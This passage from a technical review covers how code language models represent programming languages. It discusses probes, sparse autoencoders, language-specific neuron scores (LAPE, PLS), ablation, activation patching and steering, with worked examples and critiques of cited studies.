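With 30 pairs, an average cosine of 0.1 between the pairs' difference vectors still gives a usable direction. At 0.02, the direction is unreliable because its expected cosine with the true direction is only 0.62, though 300 pairs would raise this to 0.93. Low agreement is a reason to collect more pairs before concluding that no direction exists.

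Computing the direction on each of two random halves of the problems is usually the more informative check, because it tests the average the researcher will use. It also works when the prompts don't come in pairs.

High agreement between pair differences doesn't rule out a confound, because a difference in the last token can also recur in every pair. Kulumba and colleagues note that cosine similarities in late layers tend to be inflated because hidden states there point in similar directions. Subtracting one hidden state in a pair from the other cancels the component they share, so the agreement between pair differences is less inflated.

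### New problems and new sources

Agreement measures how precise a direction is, and accuracy on held-out problems and sources shows whether the direction still separates the languages on other prompts. The direction and the cutoff have to stay fixed for these tests.

If accuracy falls on a new collection, the cutoff may be the only problem. Suppose the new programs are all longer, which raises every score by the same large amount. A fixed cutoff would then classify every program as Rust, giving 50% accuracy on an even mix, although each Rust program still scores above each Python program. The AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen Rust program scores higher than a randomly chosen Python one, would remain at 1. Low accuracy with a high AUC therefore indicates a shift common to both languages. If the AUC falls as well, the direction probably depended on something particular to the first collection.

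### Sparse probes on nine code languages

The probes described so far use every number in the hidden state. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues studied how few neurons a probe needs. A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier that uses at most $k$ neurons, so with $k=1$ it amounts to a cutoff on a single neuron's activation. They trained these probes for over 100 features in seven Pythia models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

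Choosing neurons by the difference between their mean activations on the two sides worked about as well as searching for the provably best subset, and took 0.3 seconds instead of 53. Averaged over all models and features, the best single neuron in the best layer reached an F1 score (defined below) of 0.83, and eight neurons reached 0.89. A randomly chosen neuron reached 0.57, which is the baseline for single-neuron results.

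Their code set contained 5,397 sequences from GitHub files in Python, XML, Java, C++, HTML, C, Go, PHP and JavaScript. The researchers labeled the files with a language-recognition program and kept only those it classified with more than 90% confidence. This filter probably made the task easier by removing files with ambiguous syntax.

The researchers give Python code as an example of a feature that seems to have its own neuron, usually in a middle layer. In the 1B model, one neuron at layer 6 responded to the word `return` in Go code but not in the other languages. HTML and XML had the lowest accuracy, which the researchers attribute to the plain text in those files. Many of the code neurons stopped responding inside comments, so "Go code" may be a better label for a neuron like this than "Go file".

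Natural languages and text sources gave similar results. The researchers used 28,084 sequences from European Parliament proceedings in nine languages and 8,413 sequences from nine data sources, such as Wikipedia and patents. They found single neurons for French and for US patents that looked as specialised as the one for Go. The French neuron also responded to French names in other languages. Topic is less likely to explain the French neuron than the Go neuron, because the parliamentary texts cover similar topics in every language, while the GitHub files aren't matched by topic.

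Larger models needed fewer neurons to represent programming languages, but the number needed for parts of speech changed little with model size. All seven models come from one family and were trained on the same data, and the largest is small by current standards. The results are therefore better evidence that such neurons can exist than that a current model has them.

Gurnee and colleagues are most cautious about the choice of negative examples. If the negative examples for a politician probe are all names of other people, the probe can't distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for politics in general. If they are random words, it can't distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for people in general. Random sampling also hides rare cases. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 as a detector of titles in scientific papers, yet titles made up less than half of what activated it. The rest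 were section headings, which were too rare in the random sample to lower the score. Similarly, if the comparison set contains almost no Swift, a "Rust neuron" could respond just as strongly to Swift without anyone noticing.

### What an F1 score means for one language

Precision is the share of a detector's positive answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases that it finds. F1 combines them:

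$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

In a dataset of nine equally common programming languages, a neuron that fires on all code has a recall of 1 as a Java detector but a precision of only 1/9, so its F1 is 0.20. If it fires only on five brace languages, including Java, its precision rises to 1/5 and its F1 to 0.33. In general, a neuron that always fires on $m$ of the languages, one of them Java, has an F1 of $2/(m+1)$. Six of the languages in Gurnee and colleagues' set use braces, so a neuron that fires on all six would score 0.29.

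A neuron that fires on 40% of Java programs and on nothing else has an F1 of 0.57, the same as the average for a random neuron in their comparison. Yet it would be far more specific to Java than the brace neuron, so precision and recall should be reported separately. Low precision with high recall suggests that the neuron represents something broader than Java, while high precision with low recall suggests something narrower, perhaps class declarations.

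F1 also depends on how common the positive cases are. If half the test programs are in Java and the rest are in the other eight languages, the F1 of the neuron that fires on all code rises from 0.20 to 0.67, even though the model is the same. If the other half is English text instead, its F1 is 1. Two F1 scores are comparable only if their test sets have the same proportion of negative examples and the same mix of languages among them.

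Adding neurons to a probe can make it more accurate even if none of them is specific to the language. For example, a probe might detect Java almost perfectly with two neurons, one for braces and one for object-oriented code. Gurnee and colleagues point out that when a probe is much more accurate with several neurons than with one, the cause can be either a combination like this or a feature spread over neurons that also respond to unrelated things.

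### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to find more specific units than neurons. It is a small network trained on a model's hidden states. In its basic form it computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list $z$ is much longer than $h$, and its entries are called latents. Training minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i,$$

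so the autoencoder has to reconstruct the hidden state while keeping few latents active. Each latent has a direction of its own, a column of $W_d$, and the reconstruction is a sum of a few of these directions plus a constant. Ideally, one latent would be active on Rust and nothing else. One of the autoencoders that Kantamneni and colleagues used has about 131,000 latents, of which 114 are active on a typical token.

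They tested whether autoencoder latents help with probing. For each of 113 classification tasks, including detecting C, Python and HTML, they picked the latents whose averages differed most between the two classes and trained logistic regression on them. They then chose the method with the best validation score for each task, once with the autoencoder probes among the candidates and once without. Autoencoder probes were chosen in 14 tasks, but including them slightly lowered average test performance. They also brought no average gain when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. These averages don't rule out an advantage for programming languages, but they give little reason to start with an autoencoder when the goal is accuracy.

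The choice of tokens also affected the comparison. When both kinds of probe read only the last token, the autoencoder probes beat the ordinary ones on 2.2% of the datasets. This rose to 19.6% when only the autoencoder probes could read all tokens. It fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also read all tokens and learn which to weight, so part of the autoencoder probes' apparent advantage came from reading more tokens.

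Latents can be narrower than their descriptions. One for living rooms identified the English phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC on French translations was 0.64, and it did not activate on the French phrase at all. A "loop" latent found in Python might also fail on Rust. Latents can also track a confound. On each of three news-classification tasks from the same benchmark as the code tasks, a single latent achieved an AUC of about 0.99, apparently by detecting text length. Length might also separate the code-language examples, which would be worth checking.

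This suggests using autoencoders to look for problems in a prompt set. If the latent that best separates Rust from Python responds mainly to licence headers, the researcher knows to remove them. Kantamneni and colleagues found mislabelled examples and the period-or-space confound this way, although an ordinary probe also led them to both.

### Neurons in mixture-of-experts models

Many recent models replace the feed-forward block with a mixture of experts. Each layer has many smaller feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) trained k-sparse probes on 12 models for 58 concepts in four categories, one of which was code. In all four categories, single neurons inside experts often had nearly perfect F1 scores and consistently outperformed single neurons in ordinary models. The advantage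 was larger in models whose routers send each token to a smaller share of the experts.

The researchers probed every layer and every expert and reported the best result. A model with 48 layers and 128 experts per layer has 6,144 experts to probe, while an ordinary model of the same depth has 48 layers. If the researchers used the same test data to choose the best probe and to score it, the larger search would inflate the score for experts more than the score for layers.

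They also scored each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. If 90% of those tokens are Rust, a neuron that fires on all of them has an F1 of 0.95 as a Rust detector, even though it doesn't distinguish Rust from other languages. Both effects could grow as models have more experts and activate a smaller share of them, so they might explain part of the trend. Scoring each neuron on all tokens, with its activation set to zero wherever the router skipped its expert, would measure how well it identifies Rust in the model as a whole.

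## Finding the neurons and layers that respond to one language

Sparse probes identify neurons whose activations separate one language from the rest. Studies of language-specific neurons score every neuron for every language, then switch off the neurons with the best scores for one language and check whether the model gets worse only at that language.

### An entropy score for neurons

The most common score comes from research on natural languages. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, called it language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. To compute it, a researcher runs the model on text in $K$ languages and records the share of tokens in each language, $p_k$, on which the neuron's activation is above zero. Dividing each share by their sum gives $q_k$, and the score is the entropy

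$$\mathrm{LAPE} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k \ln q_k, \qquad q_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}.$$

Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of Python tokens and on 5% of tokens in each of four other languages. The shares add up to 0.8, so $q$ is 0.75 for Python and 0.0625 for each of the others. The score is

$$-0.75\ln 0.75 - 4\times 0.0625\ln 0.0625 \approx 0.91$$

nats, the unit of entropy with natural logarithms. A neuron that is equally active in all five languages has the maximum score, $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$, and one that is active in a single language scores 0.

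Dividing by the sum discards the overall level of activity. A neuron that is active on 6% of Python tokens and 0.5% of the others also scores 0.91, though it is inactive on most tokens. Tang and colleagues therefore select the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores and also require that, in at least one language, a neuron's activation probability exceed a threshold, the 95th percentile of all such probabilities. In Llama 3.1 8B, Kargaran and colleagues put this threshold at 0.554. The earlier example neuron passes, but a neuron that fires on half of all Python tokens and never on anything else fails, despite its perfect score of 0. LAPE is therefore suited to finding neurons that stay active through most of a text, and would miss one that responds only to `def`.

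A neuron can also have a low score while responding to more than one language. If it is active on 60% of tokens in both Java and C# and on 5% in each of three other languages, it scores 1.09, well below the maximum. As *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out, a shared neuron counts as specific to each of its languages if its score is low enough. Tang and colleagues found that about a quarter of the neurons for Chinese and Japanese overlapped, and that switching off either set also hurt performance in the other language. They suggest shared characters as the reason.

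The method worked well for natural languages. In LLaMA-2 70B, about 23,000 of 2.29 million neurons qualified. Switching off the Chinese ones lowered GPT-4's rating of the model's Chinese answers from 4.30 to 2.46 on a scale from 1 to 10, while switching off randomly chosen neurons lowered it to 4.18. One answer became a mixture of traditional characters and English phrases. Most of the qualifying neurons were near the start or end of the model. The second layer had about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each, and the last four had more than 1,000 each.

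### Eleven programming languages and English

Kargaran and colleagues applied LAPE to eleven programming languages and English in Llama 3.1 8B and CodeLlama 7B. The default rules select different numbers of neurons for different languages, which makes the effects of removing them hard to compare. They therefore selected about 400 neurons, the average, for every language.

They measured the damage as a rise in perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next token of existing text. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 0.5, its perplexity is 2, and lower probabilities raise the perplexity. They count a set of neurons as effective if removing it raises perplexity more for its own language than for the others.

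In Llama 3.1, they found effective neurons for most languages. Removing 400 neurons for one language had little effect on the others, and removing more usually widened the gap between the effect on that language and the effect on the rest. The gap was smaller for Java and C#, and to some extent for C++ and HTML. Code snippets in Java and C# also aligned most closely with their counterparts in other languages, so these two languages may share more of their neurons with others.

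In CodeLlama, removing the neurons for a programming language changed perplexity little. Once the researchers had removed more than 12,500 neurons, perplexity sometimes rose more for other languages than for the intended one. Only the English neurons had a clearly larger effect on their own language than on others. The researchers suspect that CodeLlama's programming languages share neurons because its further training was mostly on code. Comparing CodeLlama with Llama 3.1 can't test this, since the two models also differ in their original training data.

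Most of the selected neurons were in layers 0 to 4 of both models, with a smaller group in layers 18 to 22. But those exclusive to one programming language were mainly in the last three layers, 29 to 31. Kargaran and colleagues attribute this to the top layers' role in choosing the next token. This is plausible, but the test can't separate the input language from the output language. A model reading a Rust file is also predicting Rust, so a neuron that responds to Rust input and one that helps predict Rust output can get the same score.

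### A score based on gradients

LAPE measures how often a neuron is active and ignores whether its activity matters. Yin and colleagues proposed the Programming Language Specialization score, or PLS, which also uses the gradient of the loss. The loss is the model's total prediction error on a program, and the gradient is the rate at which it changes as the neuron's activation $a_n$ changes. For a set $D_L$ of programs in language $L$,

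$$\mathrm{PLS}(n,L) = \mathbb{E}_{s\in D_L}\Big[\,|a_n(s)|\cdot\Big|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(s)}{\partial a_n(s)}\Big|\,\Big].$$

The product approximates the effect of switching the neuron off. If its activation is 2 and the loss falls by 0.03 for each unit of activation, setting it to zero should raise the loss by about 0.06. Because the formula uses absolute values, a neuron that makes predictions worse can score as high as one that improves them.

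Yin and colleagues select neurons in three steps. They discard neurons with low scores in every language, then keep only those whose highest score is at least 1.5 times their second-highest. Finally, they rank neurons by their highest score and keep the top 1%, assigning each to the language in which it scored highest. The ranking favours languages that produce strong activations in general. In Llama 3.1 8B, this gave 4,656 neurons for Python and only 315 for Go.

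Whether a neuron counts as specific depends on which other languages are in the comparison. Suppose a neuron has these invented PLS scores:

| Java | C++ | JavaScript | Python | Go | Ratio of top two | Specific to Java? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.67 | Yes |

If the researcher adds C# and the neuron scores 2.6 on it, the ratio falls to 1.15 and the neuron no longer counts as specific to Java, though nothing in the model has changed. LAPE also depends on which languages are included. If the neuron in the first example responded to Java instead of Python, adding C# with an activation probability of 55% would raise its score from 0.91 to 1.21, or from 57% of the old maximum to 68% of the new one. Adding an unrelated language with an activation probability of 5% would raise the score to 1.08, or 60% of the new maximum.

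The choice of comparison languages could help explain an apparent disagreement about Java in Llama 3.1 8B. Yin and colleagues compared C++, Java, Python, Go and JavaScript, and found 1,008 Java neurons whose removal damaged the model's performance on Java. Kargaran and colleagues, who had trouble finding neurons specific to Java, also included C and C#. Some of the 1,008 neurons might respond just as strongly to C#.

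### Comparing the two scores on one model

Yin and colleagues tested both scores by setting the selected neurons to zero and asking the model to solve the 164 HumanEval-X problems. A problem counted as solved if at least one of three attempts was correct. For each set of neurons, the table shows the relative change in the share of problems solved in the language the set was meant to affect, with the number of neurons in brackets. Each random set has as many neurons as the PLS set beside it.

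| Neurons for | LAPE, Llama 3.1 8B | PLS, Llama 3.1 8B | Random, Llama 3.1 8B | PLS, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Random, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | −3.6% (2,549) | −85.9% (2,290) | −34.6% | −49.2% (1,931) | −7.7% |
| Java | +4.3% (1,693) | −44.4% (1,008) | +3.7% | −47.6% (1,809) | −6.4% |
| Python | −7.7% (2,752) | −82.9% (4,656) | −18.4% | −42.9% (9,400) | −28.6% |
| Go | −2.6% (1,260) | −87.7% (315) | −5.3% | −94.0% (6,110) | −18.7% |
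| JavaScript | +15.2% (1,994) | −43.3% (1,148) | −1.5% | −18.6% (1,463) | −3.7% |

The intact Llama model solved 47.6% of the C++ problems. With 164 problems, the standard error of that figure is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.476\times 0.524}{164}} \approx 0.039,$$

or about 4 percentage points. The LAPE set lowered the C++ result by 1.7 points, which could easily be chance. The PLS set lowered it by 41 points, from 47.6% to 6.7%. Even the 15% improvement in JavaScript under LAPE is only 6 points.

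Strangely, switching off 2,290 random neurons harmed the model's C++ performance far more than switching off 2,549 neurons chosen by LAPE. This may be because LAPE selects neurons that are quiet in most languages, while a random set includes some that are needed for every language. The study's definition of a neuron could also explain the result. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 feed-forward neurons (14,336 in each of 32 layers), but the study's percentages imply about 1.37 million units. Yin and colleagues also switch off units in the attention modules, which LAPE was not designed to score. A random set drawn from all 1.37 million units isn't a fair baseline for a score that considers only the feed-forward ones.

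The random results also vary a lot. The 2,290 random neurons cut JavaScript by 38.8%, but a random set of 4,656, matched to the Python set, cut it by only 8.9%. This difference of 12 points is more than twice its standard error, so which neurons are in the set seems to matter. The study gives one result per random set. Ten or twenty random draws would show how unusual the damage from a PLS set is.

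### Damage to the other languages

If neurons are specific to one language, removing them should leave the others mostly unchanged. The 315 Go neurons in Llama come closest to this. Removing them cut Go from 34.8% to 4.3%, while Java didn't change, Python fell by 3.9% and JavaScript rose by 7.5%. C++ fell by 19.2%, compared with 10.3% when random neurons were removed.

Removing the C++ neurons had wider effects. It cut Java by 35.8%, Go by 28.1% and JavaScript by 23.9%, while Python rose by 3.9%. Removing the matching random set cut Go slightly more and JavaScript much more, but cut Java by only 14.8%. So only Java fell more than it did with random removal, which is consistent with the syntax that C++ and Java share.

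The Python set in Llama is hard to call specific to Python, because it cut Python by 82.9% and JavaScript by 77.6%. In Qwen, the Python set cut JavaScript by only 1.2%, so the strong link between the two languages doesn't hold for all code models.

The 1.5 rule did not prevent the damage to JavaScript because it applies to neurons one at a time. Suppose every neuron in the set has a JavaScript score equal to 60% of its Python score. Each one passes, because its Python score is 1.67 times its JavaScript score, but removing all 4,656 does roughly 60% as much damage to JavaScript as to Python. With thousands of neurons, this can be enough to stop the model from writing either language. A researcher who needs a set specific to one language should therefore also check the summed scores of the whole set.

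PLS selects neurons by estimating how much their removal would hurt the target language, so a large drop in that language is weaker evidence for specificity than it looks. A better control than random neurons would be a set with equally high C++ scores that fails the 1.5 rule. If removing that set damages C++ just as much but also ruins the other four languages, the rule selects for something specific to C++. Yin and colleagues tested a similar set, made up of 12,087 neurons that are important in all five languages. Removing it reduced every score to zero, but it is about 2.6 times as large as the Python set and more than five times as large as the C++ set.

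Research on natural languages supports the same conclusion. *CRANE* (2026) selects neurons by their relevance to the model's output and compares them with LAPE sets of the same size in LLaMA-2 7B. Removing the LAPE neurons caused small drops that were similar across languages. Removing the neurons *CRANE* selected for Vietnamese lowered accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test from 37% to 22%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answer choices.

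The results for LAPE may also depend on the intervention. Setting a neuron to zero removes its contribution, but zero can be a normal value for that neuron. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes a set of English neurons, most of which had a negative average activation on English text. These averages were within about half a standard deviation of zero. Setting the neurons to zero did no detectable damage, but setting them to their average on other languages, about 1.5 standard deviations away, did cause damage. The equivalent for a Rust neuron is to insert its average activation on other programming languages, which is worth trying before concluding that a set of neurons has no effect.

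A drop in the number of solved problems also doesn't show why the model failed. A model fails the C++ tests whether it answers in correct Python or writes C++ with a missing semicolon. Recording the language of each answer and whether it compiles would distinguish these cases.

### Copying activations from one run to another

Ablation shows which parts of a model are necessary for a language, while activation patching shows which parts are sufficient to change the model's output. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes patching as three runs. The researcher first runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces one component's activation with the stored value from the first run. If the model now answers "Paris", that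 component carries information that determines the answer. Repeating the third run for each component shows which ones have this effect.

A program rarely has the same number of tokens in two programming languages, which makes the prompts harder to compare. The last token of one prompt has an obvious counterpart in the other, but most earlier tokens don't.

The choice of prompts and measure can change which parts of the model appear to matter. Some earlier studies added random noise to the subject of the sentence, while others used a second valid prompt. In GPT-2-XL, Zhang and Nanda found a clear peak near layer 16 when they added noise, but it almost disappeared when they instead swapped one landmark for another. They suspect that noise puts the model in a state it never normally reaches, and they recommend swapping. Contrast pairs of programs follow this recommendation because both programs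 are ordinary prompts.

They also recommend measuring the difference between the logits of two answers, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. Suppose a model gives `def` a probability of 0.999 and `fn` 0.001, and patching raises `fn` to 0.05. The difference in probability moves from −0.998 to −0.90, about a tenth of the way to zero, while the difference in logits moves from −6.9 to −2.9, more than half of the way. The choice of measure can therefore change which components look important.

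### How the search decides what looks localised

Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, used patching to test whether a small group of components determines which programming language a model writes. They studied five base models and their instruction-tuned versions, with Rust, C# and PHP as target languages. Their main prompts were 64 pairs built from four templates, such as one for a function that adds two numbers. Each prompt ends in a comment naming the language, so the next token should be a keyword that begins a function.

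At that point, they compare the probability of keywords and symbols from the target language with that of Python ones:

$$\Delta = \sum_{t\in V_{\text{target}}} p(t) - \sum_{t\in V_{\text{Python}}} p(t).$$

A value near 1 means the model is about to write the target language, and a value near −1 means it is about to write Python. On the template prompts, the values for the two sides of a pair differed by about 1.6 on average.

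A component is either an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention module) or a whole feed-forward block. Kumar and colleagues replaced each component's activation with its average over the prompts and ranked the components by how far $\Delta$ fell. They kept the top 12 or the top 40 and copied those components' activations from the target prompt into the Python prompt. They then started with the strongest component and added others until the group produced 90% of the full effect. They called this group a circuit, compared it with 30 random groups of the same size, and corrected for the number of tests.

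| Result | Base models, 12 components | Base models, 40 components | Instruction-tuned, 12 components | XLCoST prompts, 12 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit beats random groups | 1 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 0 of 10 |
| Patching moves $\Delta$ above zero | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 0 of 10 |
| Significant shift away from the target | 2 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 0 of 10 |

A study that stopped at 12 components would have concluded that the choice of language is almost never localised, while one that used 40 would have found it localised in 40% of cases. Kumar and colleagues recommend reporting the result for a range of component counts. Giving each count as a percentage of the model's total would also help, because 40 components are about 4% of the 1,056 of this kind in CodeLlama 7B but about 10% of the 408 in DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B.

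The six successes were statistically significant, but most of their effects were small. Patching had to raise $\Delta$ by roughly 0.7 to 0.9 to bring it to zero. Four of the six circuits raised it by less than 0.07. The other two raised it by 0.61 (C# in DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B) and 1.25 (PHP in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B). Only the PHP circuit made the Python prompt favour the target language. If a circuit must have a large effect as well as beat the random groups, between zero and two of the 15 qualify.

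The test also favours the chosen circuits in two ways. It treats the 64 pairs as independent, although they come from only four templates. The researchers also don't describe testing circuits on pairs that weren't used to find them, which gives the chosen circuits an advantage over random groups. Finding circuits on two templates and testing them on the other two would be a stricter check.

Because $\Delta$ is a difference in probabilities, a circuit can shift the model's logits considerably toward `fn` but barely change $\Delta$, as in the example above. Some circuits with shifts in $\Delta$ near zero might therefore look stronger on the logit measure.

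The prompts mattered even more. Kumar and colleagues repeated the analysis on 128 pairs of XLCoST programs, for C# and PHP only. The two sides differed by no more than 0.012, and the analysis found no successful circuits. The models were the same, but these prompts stop at the end of the program, where a keyword from either language is unlikely to come next. With $\Delta$ near zero on both sides, patching has nothing to change. The result is therefore little evidence about whether the models represent C#. A fairer test on natural programs would stop each one just before a function definition.

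The template result has the opposite weakness. A model that writes `def` after a comment naming Python is following an instruction, so the 1.6 doesn't measure its default preference. On ten plain requests with no language comment, the models leaned toward Python in 12 of 15 cases, but the values were much smaller. The negative averages were between zero and about −0.07 in CodeLlama and DeepSeek, and between −0.2 and −0.4 in Qwen.

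Patching sometimes had the opposite of the intended effect. In CodeLlama 7B, copying activations from C# prompts made the model more likely to write Python. All five results of this kind came from searches that failed to find a small circuit and returned every candidate, including components in late layers. A late activation depends heavily on the text before it, so copying it into another prompt can create a state that fits neither prompt. The model then seems to fall back on the language requested in the comment, Python. A researcher who finds a reversed effect should check the size of the circuit before trying to explain it.

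Even a successful circuit is less localised than a set of neurons. For Rust in CodeLlama 7B, the search returned a single component, the feed-forward block in layer 9. That block has 11,008 neurons, more than the total number of language-specific neurons that PLS selected for five languages in Llama 3.1.

### Separating the model from the language

The successful circuits were in different layers in different models. To tell whether such a difference comes from the model or the language, a study has to vary both. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) used the smallest such design, with two languages (Python and Rust) and two models (Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B). If Python and Rust differ in the same way in both models, that suggests the difference comes from the languages, and the same reasoning applies to differences between the models.

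The study measures individual constructs, 58 in Python and 57 in Rust. For a `for` loop, one family of prompts contains real loops and varies everything else. A second family contains the word `for` only in strings, comments or variable names. At each layer, $A$ is the set of units with an absolute activation above 0.5 on all the loop prompts, and $B$ is the corresponding set for the word alone. The concept fraction is the share of $A$ that isn't in $B$:

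$$\frac{|A\setminus B|}{|A|}.$$

If 200 units respond to loops and 170 of them also respond to the word, the fraction that respond to loops but not the word is 0.15. Excluding the 170 controls for the presence of the keyword, which most contrasts between languages can't do.

| Measurement | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean concept fraction, Python | 0.074 | 0.097 |
| Mean concept fraction, Rust | 0.215 | 0.201 |
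| Layer with the highest fraction, Python | About 19 of 28 | 6 to 7 of 32 |
| Layer with the highest fraction, Rust | About 17 of 28 | 6 to 7 of 32 |

The fraction was 2.91 times as high in Rust as in Python in Qwen and 2.07 times as high in DeepSeek. Wilam attributes this to Rust's stricter syntax, which makes its constructs more distinctive. But the two lists contain different kinds of items. More than half of the Python list is built-in functions, which average only 0.024 in Qwen, while most of the Rust list is types, traits and similar items, which average 0.200. Without these two groups, the ratios fall to about 1.7 and 1.5. Most matched constructs still score higher in Rust. The fraction was 7.2 times as high for `return` and 4.4 times as high for `if`, but Python's `import` scored higher than Rust's `use`.

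Largely the same constructs had high fractions in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust. The layer differed between the models by 10 or more in both languages. Under this design, the difference can be attributed to the models, but its cause can't be identified because the two differ in training data, architecture and starting weights.

The fixed threshold of 0.5 might also contribute to the difference in layers. If activations are generally larger in one model, or grow faster from layer to layer, they cross the threshold at a different depth. Wilam reports that almost all units in Qwen's late layers exceed it. A threshold set for each layer, such as the top 5% of activations, would show how much of the difference remains. The units also seem to be entries of the vector that the feed-forward block adds to the residual stream, rather than neurons inside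 the block, so the results aren't directly comparable with those for LAPE.

The two languages share some of these units. Wilam paired seven constructs with similar roles and measured the overlap between their concept-only sets as a fraction of the smaller set. The average was 0.39 in DeepSeek and 0.20 in Qwen. Loops overlapped strongly in both models, while `def` and `fn` overlapped least, at 0.15 in DeepSeek and 0.04 in Qwen. Studies that use function definitions as their only template may therefore exaggerate how far apart the languages are.

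Qwen also had one group that spelling doesn't explain, made up of nine Rust terms connected with types and traits, including `Option`, `Iterator` and `Copy`. Their average overlap in layer 14 was 0.535, compared with 0.112 for random groups. DeepSeek had no such group.

The causal evidence covers only Python in Qwen. Switching off the concept-only units for `import`, `try`, `while` and `assert` reduced the probability of the right token more when the construct was real than when the word merely appeared. Random sets of the same size did not have this effect. The effects were small, at about 3% to 5% of the probability. Results were weaker for function definitions and `for` loops, and the test failed for `break`, where random units had a larger effect than the selected ones. The effects were strongest in layers 18 to 21, which supports the finding that these constructs appear late in Qwen.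 No ablation has yet confirmed that layers 6 and 7 matter most in DeepSeek. A probe or patch aimed at layer 19 because that layer worked in Qwen could therefore miss the relevant layers in DeepSeek, so the search over layers has to be repeated for each model.

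## Testing a language direction by steering generated code

Steering with a language direction tests whether the direction affects what the model writes. Suppose a request that names no language normally produces Python. If it produces C++ when the researcher adds the C++ direction, something in that direction influences the choice of language. Further tests are needed to tell whether the direction does more than make the model likely to write `#include` first.

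### The procedure

1. Compute the direction on one group of problems, and choose the layer and the strength on a second group.
2. On a third group, generate code for neutral prompts with and without the direction.
3. Repeat this with prompts that request the opposite language, for instance Python while steering toward C++.
4. Score each output for language, correctness and fluency separately.

The search in the first step can be large. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steered prose between calm and storm, tried 8 strengths at each of 28 layers, or 224 combinations. It scored control and coherence separately. Steering worked best in the middle layers at moderate to high strengths, but high strengths also made the text less coherent. Steering from calm to storm was easier than steering back, so a researcher who has steered Python prompts toward C++ should also test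 the reverse.

A steering strength chosen only for how well it controls the output will tend to ruin the text. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used the highest strength that kept incoherent answers at or below 10%. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of models that agree too readily with their users, tuned the strength on half of its questions, choosing the value that moved the result furthest from the average result of ten random vectors. For code, a sensible way to combine these methods is to use the highest strength that lowers the share of programs that compile by less than 10 percentage points, and to compare the results with those from random vectors of the same length.

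These invented results for 100 prompts show why the scores have to stay separate:

| Setting | Outputs in C++ | C++ that compiles | C++ that passes its tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt, no steering | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Neutral prompt, moderate steering | 60 | 54 | 31 |
| Neutral prompt, strong steering | 93 | 22 | 4 |
| Prompt that asks for C++, no steering | 99 | 93 | 55 |

Strong steering scores highest on language but produces only four working programs. With moderate steering, 52% of the C++ programs pass the tests, close to the 56% that pass when the prompt asks for C++. The prompted C++ result is a better baseline than the model's Python result because base code models score higher on Python than on their other languages, as Kumar and colleagues point out. Fluency needs its own score because a complete program with one wrong comparison and a line repeated until the output limit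 both fail the tests.

Unit tests call a function by name, but a neutral prompt leaves out the function's signature. The prompt can instead specify a one-word name such as `solve`, whose casing doesn't reveal the language.

### Strength relative to the hidden state

A steering strength of 2 means little by itself, because the effect depends on how long the direction and the hidden state are. Xenos and colleagues therefore define strength as a fraction of the hidden state's length:

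$$h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\hat v,$$

where $\hat v$ is the direction rescaled to length 1. Take a hidden state of length 100 and a C++ direction of length 20. Adding the direction once gives $\alpha = 20/100 = 0.2$, and if the two are perpendicular, the hidden state turns by about 11°. At a later layer, where the hidden state has length 250, adding a vector of length 20 gives only $\alpha = 0.08$ and a turn of less than 5°. A researcher who used one fixed vector length throughout might conclude that the later layer doesn't respond to steering, when in fact the push was weaker.

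Coefficient ranges also differ between models. *Playing Devil's Advocate* used coefficients up to 5,000 for Gemma but only up to 500 for Qwen, because Qwen's activations were smaller at the chosen layer.

Relative strength doesn't make layers fully comparable, so it still has to be chosen separately for each layer. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports a length of about 75 at layer 22 of a small model and 188 at layer 24. The force its coefficients apply is proportional to that length, so the same coefficients pushed about 2.5 times as hard at layer 24, and the output became incoherent.

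It also helps to report strength as a multiple of the original difference between the two sets of prompts. In the example, a multiple of 1 moves the average Python prompt to the position of the average C++ prompt. A multiple of 4.5 gives $\alpha = 0.9$ and moves it far beyond typical C++ prompts.

### Three models and five pairs

In March 2026, Rahman and colleagues applied much of this procedure to CodeGemma-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Only one of their five pairs contrasts programming languages (Python and C++). The other four contrast libraries: PyTorch with TensorFlow for neural networks, Matplotlib with Seaborn for plots, NumPy with CuPy for arrays, and the C++ Standard Template Library (STL) with Boost.

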